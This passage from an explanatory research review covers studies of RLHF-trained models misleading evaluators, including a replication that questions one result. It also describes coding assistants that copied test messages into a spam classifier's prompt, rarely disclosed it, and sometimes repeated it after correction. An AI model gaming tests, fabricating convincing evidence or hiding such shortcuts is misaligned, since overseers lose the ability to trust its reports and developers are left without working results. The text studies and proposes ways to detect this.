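Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and all of the evaluators' tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed at least one of the evaluators'. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being careless.

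*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a partial replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only the opening, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. Neither the reward models nor the policy could do much to favour correct answers, so the policy could improve its reward mainly by sounding persuasive.

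Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question-answering rewards, with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the other changes but again shortened the passages for the policy and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but not all of the difference between the two studies.

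The replication didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models stands. But it undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such models. This criticism applies less to the programming result, although the training setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, unverified claims became about 4% more common and weasel words about 10% more common.

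### Research delegated to AI

Researchers could measure the exploitation in these studies because they already knew the answers. When a developer delegates research to an AI system, the developer may not learn the true result for months, if ever, and the system's own report may be most of the evidence. The system may also have helped build the test meant to check its work.

This can happen in ordinary work. A developer with a small spam classifier asked a coding assistant to add new, more varied examples to its prompt, because the classifier kept misclassifying certain test messages. The assistant copied the failing messages into the prompt. Many of those messages then passed, and the developer learned why only by reading the new examples. The Redwood Research post discussed earlier calls this behaviour apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tries to make its work look finished instead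 of finishing it.

The developer then gave a similar request to four models, 20 times each. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models disclosed the copying in two of those 26 runs. In five of the 26, the model copied test messages again after a follow-up message pointed out the problem and asked for new examples. The trial used one simple task and didn't measure how much the copying inflated the classifier's score.

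This can mislead a grader even if the assistant makes no claim about its work, because the higher test score itself suggests that the work succeeded. A tool-using judge that reran the same test would confirm the score. To catch the problem, the judge would have to compare the new examples with the test messages, or try the classifier on messages the assistant had never seen.

The developer proposes building this comparison into evaluations, with one score that a model could inflate and another that it could not. Comparing the two would show how much of the apparent success was real. The second score is easy to get for a spam filter, which can be tested on fresh messages, but it may not exist for a proposed experiment or a safety evaluation. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could help in such cases by pointing out a hidden assumption or a confound, but they haven't tested this.
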